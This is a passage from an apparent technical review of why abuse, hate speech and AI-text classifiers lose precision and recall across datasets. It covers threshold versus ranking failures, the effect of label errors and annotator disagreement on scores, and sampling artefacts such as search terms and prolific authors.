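| Davidson | **0.98 / 0.98** | 0.57 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.27 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.14 | 0.77 / 0.63 |
| Waseem | 0.96 / 0.53 | **0.77 / 0.78** | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.22 / 0.02 | 0.44 / 0.11 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.43 / 0.11 |
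| Formspring | 0.99 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.17 | **0.53 / 0.57** | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.06 | 0.65 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.12 | 0.87 / 0.47 |
| Insults | 0.97 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.68 | **0.75 / 0.70** | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.59 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
| Stormfront | 0.97 / 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.24 | **0.55 / 0.60** | 0.49 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.17 |
| Wikipedia toxicity | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.86 | 0.36 / 0.35 | **0.51 / 0.93** | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
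| Civil Comments | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.79 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.58 / 0.89 | **0.80 / 0.57** | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Wikipedia attacks | 0.98 / 0.75 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.30 | **0.84 / 0.77** |
| Share positive | 83% | 31% | 6% | 27% | 11% | 10% | 6% | 12% |

Opposite movements are common in this grid, but a fall in both scores is more common. The 56 cross-dataset tests divide as follows:

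| Compared with | Both fall | Precision falls, recall rises | Precision rises, recall falls | Both rise | One unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same classifier on its own dataset | 30 | 6 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| The target's own classifier | 38 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Precision is high in the Davidson column mainly because most of the tweets are positive. Every classifier has a precision of at least 0.95 there, even the one trained on Stormfront, which finds only 15% of the positive tweets. A program that flagged every tweet would have a precision of 0.83.

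The results for the Wikipedia toxicity and Civil Comments classifiers are consistent with an effect of label breadth, since their datasets each combine six kinds of abuse. On Insults, both have higher recall than the classifier trained on that dataset (0.86 and 0.79 against 0.70), but their precision is about 20 points lower. Insults to celebrities count as negative in that dataset, so a general toxicity classifier is likely to flag them and lose precision. But the two classifiers' training datasets are also the largest, with about 128,000 and 1.4 million messages, and Larochelle and Khoury attribute the high recall to the variety of messages as well as the range of behaviour. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The Wikipedia toxicity classifier also has an unfair advantage on Wikipedia attacks, because its training data overlaps with that test set.

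Signal detection theory suggests that the two classifiers' results on Formspring differ more because of their thresholds than because of how well they rank posts. Precision, recall and prevalence imply false positive rates of about 20% for the Wikipedia toxicity classifier and 3% for the Formspring one. Combined with recall, these rates give similar sensitivities (d′) of 1.8 and 2.0, but very different criteria of −0.1 and 0.8. On the Wikipedia toxicity comments, however, the Formspring classifier has a sensitivity of only 1.8, against 2.7 for the classifier trained there, so it is worse at recognising toxic comments as well as having a stricter threshold. These estimates assume normal distributions and cannot show whether a low criterion comes from shifted scores or from a broader definition of abuse.

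Classifiers trained on other datasets do worst on Stormfront. On average, about a third of the posts they flag are positive, and they find only about a sixth of the positive posts. Many of the hateful posts use racist imagery, such as a remark about someone's "African blood", instead of the usual slurs. A slur used casually, without a deliberate attack, is labelled negative. The classifiers miss hateful posts that lack the usual slurs, which lowers recall, and flag negative posts that contain them, which lowers precision. The Formspring classifier has the only high precision in the column, 0.66, but it flagged only about 20 posts.

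Larochelle and Khoury offer another explanation for the low precision across the grid, where each classifier averages between 0.45 and 0.63. They mapped the most characteristic words of each class by meaning and found that, across most of the map, similar, neutral words marked the positive class in one dataset and the negative class in another. A classifier that has learned such a word as a sign of abuse will flag harmless messages in other datasets.

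They also combined the eight classifiers in several ways and trained a new one on the eight merged datasets. The table shows the results averaged over the eight test sets.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if most classifiers flag | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Follow the most confident classifier | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Flag if any classifier is at least 95% confident, otherwise follow the most confident | 0.65 | 0.64 |
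| Combine the outputs with trained weights | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Flag if any classifier flags | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| One classifier trained on the merged data | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Each dataset's own classifier | 0.72 | 0.74 |

A sixth way of combining the classifiers, adding up their probabilities, did about as well as following the most confident one. A majority vote flags only messages that fit most of the eight datasets' definitions of abuse, while flagging on any single vote accepts messages that fit any of them, so the first acts like a narrow classifier and the second like a broad one. The merged classifier has the best balance of precision and recall among the combined methods and comes close to the datasets' own classifiers on average, although 86% of its training messages are from Civil Comments. On Stormfront it still has only 0.40 and 0.38, against 0.55 and 0.60 for the classifier trained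 there. Each method was tested only on datasets it had partly learned from, so the results show that one classifier can serve several known datasets, but not how well it would do on a new one.

### Two forums with the same topic

Sokolova and Bobicev (2018), in *Corpus Statistics in Text Classification of Online Data*, compared two much more similar datasets, and proposed that noisier text explains the differences in precision and recall. They took 984 and 970 posts from two sections of one health forum, labelled in the same way as confusion, encouragement, gratitude or facts. They trained classifiers on each set and tested them on the other. For the in-dataset scores they used cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the posts, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every post has been tested. These are the results with their best set of features:

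| Training | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.744 |
| A | B | 0.621 | 0.539 | 0.537 |
| B | B | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.630 |
| B | A | 0.632 | 0.579 | 0.565 |

Recall fell more than precision in both directions. With plain word counts as features, precision rose from 0.629 to 0.639 when the classifier trained on A was applied to B, while recall fell from 0.639 to 0.484.

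Sokolova and Bobicev measured noise as the share of distinct words that occur only once, which was 43% in A and 46% in B. They suggest that the cleaner, more informative posts in A help a classifier be precise, and that the more varied posts in B show it a wider range of examples of each class, so it recognises more of them in other data.

Their significance tests give this little support. For the two directions of transfer, the P values are 0.66 for F1 and 0.28 for recall, so chance could easily explain the differences. The in-dataset F1 scores don't differ significantly either (P = 0.12). They get a significant result (P = 0.01) only when they pool F1 with precision, but F1 is partly calculated from precision, so the pooled figures aren't independent evidence. Each single-score test also compares only three results with three others, with one result per feature set on each side.

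A simpler explanation for the higher in-dataset scores on A is that its remaining posts may have been easier to classify. The researchers removed posts on which the annotators disagreed, which took out 337 of 1,321 posts from A but only 30 of 1,000 from B. The recall figures are also averages weighted by class size, which makes them equal to accuracy, so a higher figure doesn't mean that a classifier found more of any particular class.

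### Telling a misplaced threshold from lost ranking

AUC helps to separate these causes because it ignores the threshold. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens messages for harm, contains an extreme case. On messages about gambling harm, the service's risk scores had an AUC of 1.000, so every harmful message scored higher than every harmless one, but its decision rule still missed 14.4% of the harmful messages. A better threshold would have caught them all with no false positives.

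Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, found both kinds of failure in detectors of AI-generated text. They trained RoBERTa separately on HC3 PLUS, mainly questions answered by people and by ChatGPT, and on artem9k, a more varied collection. The first test set contains 1,199 news articles by people and 3,597 that three open language models wrote from the same headlines. The second contains introductions to Wikipedia articles, half of them written by a version of GPT-3. They used a classification threshold of 0.5 throughout.

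| Training | Test | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| artem9k | News | 0.995 | 0.478 | 0.001 |
| HC3 PLUS | News | 0.806 | 0.997 | 0.434 |
| artem9k | Wikipedia | 0.908 | 0.872 | 0.170 |

On news, the artem9k detector misses half of the AI-written articles, and the HC3 PLUS detector wrongly flags over 40% of the human ones. The AUC and the error counts together show that changing the threshold would largely fix the first problem but not the second. If we pair AI-written articles with human ones among those the artem9k detector did not flag, the AI-written article scores higher in about 99% of pairs. A lower threshold would therefore catch most of the missed articles while wrongly flagging few human ones. Among the articles that the HC3 PLUS detector did flag, the AI-written one scores higher in only about 56% of pairs, so a higher threshold would lose AI-written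 articles almost as fast, in proportion, as it cleared human ones.

The artem9k detector shows both problems when it is tested on Wikipedia instead of news. Recall rises, precision falls from nearly 1 to 0.84, and the ranking gets worse. Morloher and colleagues suggest that the detector may misclassify formal human prose as machine-written. But the AI-written Wikipedia texts were also closer to its training data, which included GPT-3 texts and nothing from the three models that wrote the news articles. The researchers acknowledge that they changed the subject matter and the language model at the same time.

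Knowing that the threshold is wrong does not show which one is right, and neither does the curve behind AUC, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out. Morloher and colleagues propose choosing a threshold on held-out texts from the source dataset, but the scores may shift again on the target. *DACTYL* (2025) chose a threshold this way to give one of its detectors a precision of 99%. The detector's false positive rate was 0.36% on the source dataset but 92% on another, where its recall was 88%. It therefore flagged a larger share of the human texts than of the AI-written ones, and flagging every text would have given slightly better precision.

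On random samples of tweets, raising the threshold often fails for a different reason. Tonneau and colleagues found that offensive posts outnumbered hateful ones among the tweets the best classifier ranked highest for English, Arabic and Portuguese, and for the United States and Kenya. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% for any language or country.

Differences in what the labels mean can also lower the AUC. In the nested-class example, a perfect detector of offensive texts has an AUC of 0.89 when scored on hate, because it gives merely offensive texts the same score as hateful ones. A perfect detector of hate has an AUC of only 0.67 when scored on offensiveness, because it gives two thirds of the offensive texts the same score as harmless ones.

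## What do errors and disagreements in the labels do to the scores?

Precision, recall and the other scores count every disagreement with the annotators' label as an error by the classifier, but sometimes the label is wrong or the text has no single right answer.

### Three meanings of annotation quality

Researchers use "annotation quality" to mean three things. One is how many labels break the guidelines. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German newspaper comment that calls someone a pig and urges others to do what "the people in bolivia" did. Its label was "not hate speech", although the guidelines cover insults and threats.

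Labels also depend on how clear the guidelines are. If the guidelines leave a case open, two annotators can both follow them and choose different labels. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, call a label incorrect if the text has one true label and the annotator chose another. They call it inconsistent if several labels are defensible and the annotators labelled similar cases differently. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles with labelled names, the football club Fiorentina is labelled an organisation, but "Japan", meaning the national football team, is labelled a location.

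Annotators can still disagree when they understand the task and give their best judgement. Questions such as "Is this comment toxic?" can have more than one reasonable answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that somebody must be wrong.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that helps to separate the effects of vague guidelines from those of personal judgement. Three groups of 20 people, each group with different instructions, labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson data as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

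| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinion, and members of both groups disagreed about mostly the same posts. The crowd workers who originally labelled these tweets had a definition and one paragraph of explanation, so their labels probably contain a good deal of personal judgement too.

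Labels that depend on personal judgement are hard to reproduce. Suppose that 60% of possible annotators would call a certain post hateful. A majority vote of three random annotators will then label it hateful 65% of the time. Two teams that ask the same question and recruit from the same population will give the post different labels 46% of the time. When they do, a classifier that gives the post either label will be wrong in one of the two datasets. With 21 annotators per team, the teams would still disagree 29% of the time.

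### How many labels are wrong?

Klie and colleagues surveyed dataset papers and found that only 18% of those with human annotation reported an error rate for their labels. The mean rate was 8.3% and the median 6.0%, mostly from checks of a subset of the data. About half reported agreement between annotators, and a third reported no estimate of quality. Klie and colleagues rated quality control as subpar in about 30% of the papers, which reported no checks and at most merged several labels per text. They expect quality control to be worse in datasets generally, because their sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences.

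Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio. For each one, they used a classifier to find examples where its prediction conflicted with the label, and showed these to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. These are the text datasets, which contain newsgroup posts sorted by topic and reviews sorted by sentiment:

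| Dataset | Checked | Counted as wrong | No majority for any answer | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 93 | 82 | 43 | 1.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 552 | 2.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 430 | 3.9% |

In each text dataset, the workers reached no majority on more than half of the "errors", so many of these texts may be ambiguous rather than mislabelled. But the method also misses errors. When experts checked a sample of ImageNet pictures that the classifier had not flagged, they judged 16% of the labels wrong, which would raise the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%.

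An error rate also depends on the rule the checkers apply. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled tweets by considering other tweets from the same user. Three language models had accuracies of only 36% to 46% against the original hate speech labels, and all three did better against the new ones. If the original annotators judged each tweet on its own, they may not have been careless.

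Automatic methods can find some wrong labels, but they work best on errors that researchers have planted at random. Klie and colleagues compared 18 detection methods on nine datasets. The best methods had an average precision of 0.98 on ATIS, a set of travel enquiries with planted errors, but the best result on the real errors in IMDb was 0.35. Many of these methods train a classifier on the dataset and flag labels to which it assigns a low probability. They often miss inconsistent labels, which made up about three quarters of the hardest errors to find in CoNLL-2003 but only half of the easiest. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent labels being so common in the data that they hardly stood out.

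### What classifiers learn from wrong labels

Random errors in the training labels can do surprisingly little harm. Suppose annotators miss a share a of the positive texts and wrongly mark a share b of the negative ones, and that within each class these errors fall at random. If texts of a certain kind have a true probability p of being positive, the probability that they are labelled positive is

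q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, a true probability p of 0.90 becomes a q of 0.725, and a p of 0.10 becomes a q of 0.125. As long as a + b is below 1, a higher p always gives a higher q, so a classifier that learned q exactly would rank texts as well as one trained on correct labels. But with a threshold of 0.5, it would miss texts with p between 0.5 and 0.6, because q reaches 0.5 only when p is 0.6. A lower threshold would fix this.

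Real classifiers learn from a limited number of texts, and large classifiers can memorise individual labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) estimates the share of wrong training labels from the classifier itself. In text tasks where about 40% of the labels were wrong, the estimate was 40% to 47% after one pass through the data. Once the classifiers had fitted the wrong labels, the estimate fell to between 1% and 12% in most cases.

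Systematic errors do more lasting damage because they concentrate in particular kinds of text. If annotators mark every post with a reclaimed slur as hateful, against their guidelines, the classifier will learn that such posts are hateful. Collecting more labels from the same annotators will only make it more confident, and no threshold will separate these posts from real hate speech. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that targeted instructions reduce but do not eliminate racial bias in labelling.

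Changing the training labels for one kind of text can also affect how a classifier labels other kinds. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that checks the responses of AI systems for harmful content. After 19,033 borderline responses were relabelled as safe, the false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points. The paper concludes that the classifier had begun to treat whole topics as safe, and it reports that harmful examples on the same topics were added to correct this.

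Classifiers can learn different tasks from different groups of annotators. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared hate speech labels from expert annotators, who were feminist and anti-racism activists, with labels from crowd workers. The crowd workers were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' broader labels would tend to have low precision on a dataset labelled by the activists, even if every crowd worker had labelled carefully.

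### Annotators who disagree with themselves

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) analysed 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages that 83 people had labelled negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, by the same person or by two people, so the researchers could measure how well annotators agreed with themselves and with each other. For both, they used a form of Krippendorff's alpha that treats confusing negative with positive as worse than confusing either with neutral. They also used this measure to score their classifiers when they tested them on tweets from the dataset they were trained on.

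The Spanish labels were nearly useless. One person labelled over 95% of the 275,588 tweets, and when they labelled the same tweets again, their agreement with their own earlier labels was low (alpha = 0.244). The classifier scored barely above chance, and its score fell as the researchers added more tweets.

Two people labelled most of the German tweets, with self-agreement of 0.59 and 0.76. A classifier trained on both sets of labels soon began to get worse with more data. When the researchers trained a separate classifier on each person's labels, the one trained on the less consistent annotator's labels peaked at 30,000 tweets, while the other was still improving when the data ran out. A classifier trained on Croatian tweets alone scored 0.59, but one trained on Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian tweets together scored about 0.4. The languages are very similar, and Mozetič and colleagues attribute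 the lower score to the less reliable Serbian labels.

They propose that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper limit on a classifier's score:

| Tweets | Agreement between annotators | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Environmental issues | 0.510 | 0.397 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 |

The Polish classifier stopped improving at about 150,000 tweets, close to the annotators' level, while the English one was still improving at 90,000. But annotator agreement isn't a strict limit on a classifier's score, as the Bulgarian result shows. If two annotators each make random errors on 10% of texts in a two-class task, they agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), while a perfect classifier agrees with each of them on 90%. A classifier can also exceed the limit by learning the habits of one annotator who labelled most of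 the data. Mozetič and colleagues consider agreement below 0.4 too low to estimate the limit.

The general English classifier was trained on 90,000 tweets whose labels had good agreement, but it scored only 0.243 on tweets about environmental issues. A classifier trained on about 20,000 of the environmental tweets scored 0.397.

Cleaning the training labels usually brings modest gains. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used several language models to find suspicious labels in datasets for checking whether one text is consistent with another. Removing or reversing these labels in the training data improved the classifiers trained on it by up to 4%. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) revised the labels of 10 to 31 training texts in each of three emotion datasets. One classifier improved slightly, one got worse and one had mixed results, but so few changes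 were unlikely to have a large effect.

### Scoring a perfect classifier against imperfect labels

Errors in the test labels leave the classifier alone and change only its scores. Suppose again that the annotators miss a share a of the positive texts and wrongly mark a share b of the negative ones. Let TPR and FPR be the classifier's real recall and false positive rate, and π the real prevalence. As shares of all texts, the classifier flags

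F = π TPR + (1 − π) FPR

and the annotators label as positive

L = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b

If the annotators' errors are independent of the classifier's within each class, the share of texts that the classifier flags and the annotators label positive is

J = π TPR (1 − a) + (1 − π) FPR b

The apparent precision is J / F, and the apparent recall is J / L. For a perfect classifier, TPR is 1 and FPR is 0, so

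apparent precision = 1 − a

apparent recall = π(1 − a) / (π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts with a prevalence of 10%, annotators miss 20% of the 100 positive texts and wrongly mark 5% of the 900 negative ones as positive. They therefore give a positive label to 80 positive texts and 45 negative ones, 125 in total. A perfect classifier flags all 100 positive texts, but only 80 of them have a positive label, so its apparent precision is 80/100, or 0.80, and its apparent recall is 80/125, or 0.64. Someone reading these scores would conclude that the classifier misses over a third of the positive texts.

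The same annotators do more damage when positive texts are rarer:

| Real prevalence | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Apparent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

When 1% of texts are positive, the annotators wrongly mark about six negative texts as positive for every positive text they find. Fewer than 1% of tweets may be hateful, so a random sample of them needs far more careful labelling than a balanced dataset.

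When annotators miss positives, a classifier's apparent precision falls, and when they mark negatives as positive, its apparent recall falls. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether AI models can tell if an object is in a picture. On the new labels, models generally had higher recall and lower precision, which is the effect that removing wrong positive labels would have. Some of the models with the highest F1 scores on the old labels dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

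### When the classifier makes the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors is strong. It holds if an annotator's chance of making a mistake depends only on the true class, not on the text, which Northcutt and colleagues also assume in their method for finding label errors. But when people checked the examples the method found, most of the mistakes were systematic. A classifier trained on labels from the same annotators can learn these mistakes, and scoring it against those annotators' labels then counts them as correct.

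Take a classifier that makes as many errors as the annotators in the example, missing 20 of the 100 positive texts and flagging 45 of the 900 negative ones. Its real precision is 0.64 and its real recall is 0.80. Since it flags 125 texts and the annotators label 125 positive, its apparent precision and recall are equal, and they depend on how many errors it shares with the annotators:

| Errors shared with the annotators | Apparent precision and recall |
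|---|---|
| As many as expected by chance | 0.53 |
| 10 missed positives and 25 wrongly marked negatives | 0.76 |
| All | 1.00 |

A classifier that learns its annotators' errors can score much lower in a cross-dataset test, even if the texts are of the same kind and both teams of annotators follow the same guidelines. Suppose it has learned all the errors of its source annotators, and the target annotators make just as many errors but on unrelated texts. Its score falls from 1.00 to 0.53, although it is no worse at the task, because part of its in-dataset score came from reproducing the source annotators' mistakes.

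The RVL-CDIP collection looks like an extreme case. It contains 400,000 scanned pages of documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letters and invoices. Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed every page for *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, yet the best classifier had a reported accuracy of 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, this classifier must have matched the wrong label on at least 9.3% of them, reproducing nearly nine tenths of the errors. The errors follow patterns that a classifier could learn, since 31.3% of the pages labelled as letters are wrong but only 1.5% of those labelled as résumés. Also, 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Classifiers that use only the page image lose up to 28 points on documents from other sources,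 although identification codes stamped on the pages and other peculiarities of the collection may also contribute.

Northcutt and colleagues report a related reversal among 34 image classifiers. On the ImageNet pictures whose labels they could correct, the classifier that ranked first on the original labels came 29th on the corrected ones, and the one that ranked last came first. They suggest that larger models learn the patterns in the errors better. But the reversal may be partly due to how they chose the pictures, because they used a network called ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels and kept the pictures for which people preferred its answer. ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels, and its smaller relative ResNet-18 came first. Over the whole test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

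### Scores before and after correction

Researchers who correct a test set often save effort by checking only the texts on which a classifier and the labels disagree. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier disagreed with 597 of 1,922 HateXplain labels, and two reviewers found 335 of the 597 doubtful. The developers of HaloGuard 2.0 examined 3,107 errors by an earlier version of their classifier and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels, counting disagreements over policy separately.

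This kind of check cannot find the mistakes that the classifier and the annotators share. Suppose reviewers correctly settle every disagreement in the middle row of the last table. The apparent precision rises from 0.76 to 0.84 and the apparent recall from 0.76 to 0.91. Both are now too high, and further from the real values of 0.64 and 0.80 than before the correction, because the only wrong labels left are those that match the classifier's mistakes.

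Weber and colleagues published full scores before and after such a correction. Their test set has 1,592 comments from German newspaper sites. They ran GPT-4o three times on every comment and took its majority answer. Three people then independently relabelled the 313 comments where this answer differed from the original label. The relabelling changed 201 labels, 137 of them to hate speech, and raised the prevalence of hate speech from 20.7% to 25.2%.

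In the table, "one example" means that GPT-4o's instructions included one labelled comment. The newspaper classifier is a version of BERT trained on other comments from the same dataset. The number of comments each system flagged was calculated from the published scores and counts.

| System | Flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 614 → 620 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.49 → 0.60 |
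| GPT-4o, no examples | 432 → 396 | 0.52 → 0.76 | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 544 → 662 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.95 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| Newspaper classifier | 857 → 758 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.59 |

Weber and colleagues attribute the improvement to the corrected labels, but this is convincing only for the Moderation API. The other three systems flagged noticeably different numbers of comments the second time, although the researchers had removed only one comment and the rest were the same. The newspaper classifier had a new threshold, and GPT-4o with one example flagged over a hundred more comments. For the Moderation API, the higher prevalence alone would have raised precision to about 0.44, which accounts for roughly half of the observed rise.

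The researchers acknowledge that their procedure favours GPT-4o, since every changed label now matches the model's majority answer. It is also unclear how many of the changes corrected errors. The three annotators were unanimous on 107 of the 201 changed labels and split two to one on the other 94. In an earlier check of 91 comments, four people familiar with the guidelines each counted the comments that lacked the context needed for an accurate decision, and their counts were between 18 and 45.

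Nahum and colleagues also had experts check only the texts on which language models disagreed with the labels. They found label error rates of 6% to 21% in four datasets, and the models' scores rose by up to 15% on the corrected labels. On the dataset of summaries, the models disagreed with 39% of the labels, but the experts rejected only 17%, so the models were wrong in most of these disagreements.

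### Disagreement as information

Plank argues that merging several annotators' answers into one label discards useful information, such as whether six out of ten annotators called a post hateful or all ten did. Researchers could instead publish every annotator's answer, train classifiers on the proportions and score them against the proportions. One such score is cross-entropy, where lower is better:

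−[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

Here s is the share of annotators who chose "hateful", and p is the classifier's probability that the post is hateful. When six of ten annotators choose "hateful", a classifier that outputs 0.60 scores 0.67, and one that outputs 0.99 scores 1.85. Both outputs would count as equally correct if the only label were "hateful". Plank notes that removing texts with low agreement can make classifiers worse, and that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still test those methods against single labels.

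Röttger and colleagues want dataset makers to decide in advance whether to collect annotators' opinions or have them apply one rule. Descriptive annotation collects opinions, as a survey does. Low agreement is then a finding about the annotators rather than a fault, but the makers need to recruit a representative group, which few can afford. One study they cite had 641 annotators but only 15 texts. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same written rule, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it is unclear. Most existing datasets take neither approach, and their labels come from a mixture of instructions and opinions, so they can't reliably serve as either a survey or an application of one rule.

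A filter that removes posts needs a single rule, because it must either remove a post or leave it up, even if annotators are split six to four. Platforms also have to apply the same written policy to everyone, and Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend prescriptive labels for content moderation, as does *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023). But Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the rule may ignore the views of minorities. Records of disagreement between annotators are still useful, because they show which decisions users are likely to dispute.

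Even detailed guidelines leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. Most projects keep no such record. With one, another team could check whether a label was based on a rule that they also use, and a platform that changed a rule could find the texts to relabel.

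## How does the origin of the texts become something the classifier relies on?

A classifier can learn the wrong thing from a dataset even if every label is correct. The dataset team's choice of which texts to collect can make certain words, topics, authors or sentence patterns far more common in one class than in the other. Training leads the classifier to use any feature that separates the classes, whatever the reason for the difference.

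### From a search term to a weight

Suppose 5% of the tweets on a platform are abusive, and the share is the same among tweets containing the word "football", so the word is useless for detecting abuse. A team looking for sexism searches for complaints about female football commentators. It finds 200 tweets, all containing "football", and annotators correctly label 160 of them abusive. Other searches add 800 tweets without the word.

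| | Abusive | Harmless | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "football" | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Without "football" | 140 | 660 | 17.5% |

A logistic regression with this word as its only feature would give it a weight equal to the difference in log-odds between the two rows:

ln(160/40) − ln(140/660) = 1.39 + 1.55 = 2.94

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag every tweet that mentions football. This would help its score on an in-dataset test, because the test texts have the same imbalance. Its expected precision there is 0.80 and its recall 0.53. On the platform's ordinary football tweets, 95% of the flags would be wrong.

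The search selected tweets by their text alone, so this is covariate shift, and the label of each complete tweet is unchanged. But a classifier relies on features that many tweets share, and the search raised the abusive share of tweets containing "football" from 5% to 80%. A more complex classifier could in principle learn to rely on the complaint about women rather than the sport, but training on this dataset would not lead it to do so, because every football tweet in it matched the search.

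### Football commentators and prolific authors

Something very similar happened with the Waseem tweets. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained the same simple classifier on six datasets and compared the in-dataset macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured how many abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms. Posts without such a word, which rely on stereotypes or sarcasm, should be harder to detect.

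| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts with an abusive word | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Random, with extra abusive posts | 77% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Random, with extra abusive posts | 76% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Random, with extra abusive posts | 65% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Chosen topics or search terms | 51% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Chosen topics or search terms | 44% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Chosen topics or search terms | 33% | 70.4 |

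The Waseem score is too high for the pattern. To find out why, the researchers ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information, which for a word w is

log [P(abusive∣w) / P(abusive)]

The ten highest-ranked words in the Founta tweets are all slurs, swear words or insults. In the Waseem tweets they include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the dataset contains many sexist remarks about women in sports broadcasting.

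Wiegand and colleagues then ran a Waseem-trained classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although no more than 5% were abusive, so at most one flag in 14 was right. When they removed 25 topic words from the dataset and retrained, the in-dataset score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they instead removed the 17 search terms used to collect the dataset, it fell to 76.3. The classifier had been using the search terms as clues, treating "WomenAgainstFeminism" as a sign of abuse and "gamergate" as a sign that a tweet was harmless.

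The other two topic-based datasets have similar problems. "Hollywood" and "CBS" are among the best predictors of abuse in the Warner data, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In the Kumar data, common Arabic first names predict abuse.

A classifier can come to rely on who wrote a text, just as it can on the topic. In the Waseem dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two others wrote over 70% of the sexist ones. Even without usernames, a classifier can learn these authors' styles and favourite subjects from the text.

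Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, studied how much this matters. They calculated that a program able to recognise only the most prolific racist author and the most prolific sexist one would have a macro-F1 of 87%. (Their figure fits the variant that averages precision and recall first. The plain average of the three classes' F1 scores would be about 84%.)

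Arango and colleagues also tested two neural classifiers with published F1 scores above 93%. Mistakes had inflated both scores. The developers of the LSTM with decision trees had extracted features from the test tweets. The developers of the other classifier had duplicated the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. After correcting these mistakes, the team split the tweets again so that no author appeared in both sets.

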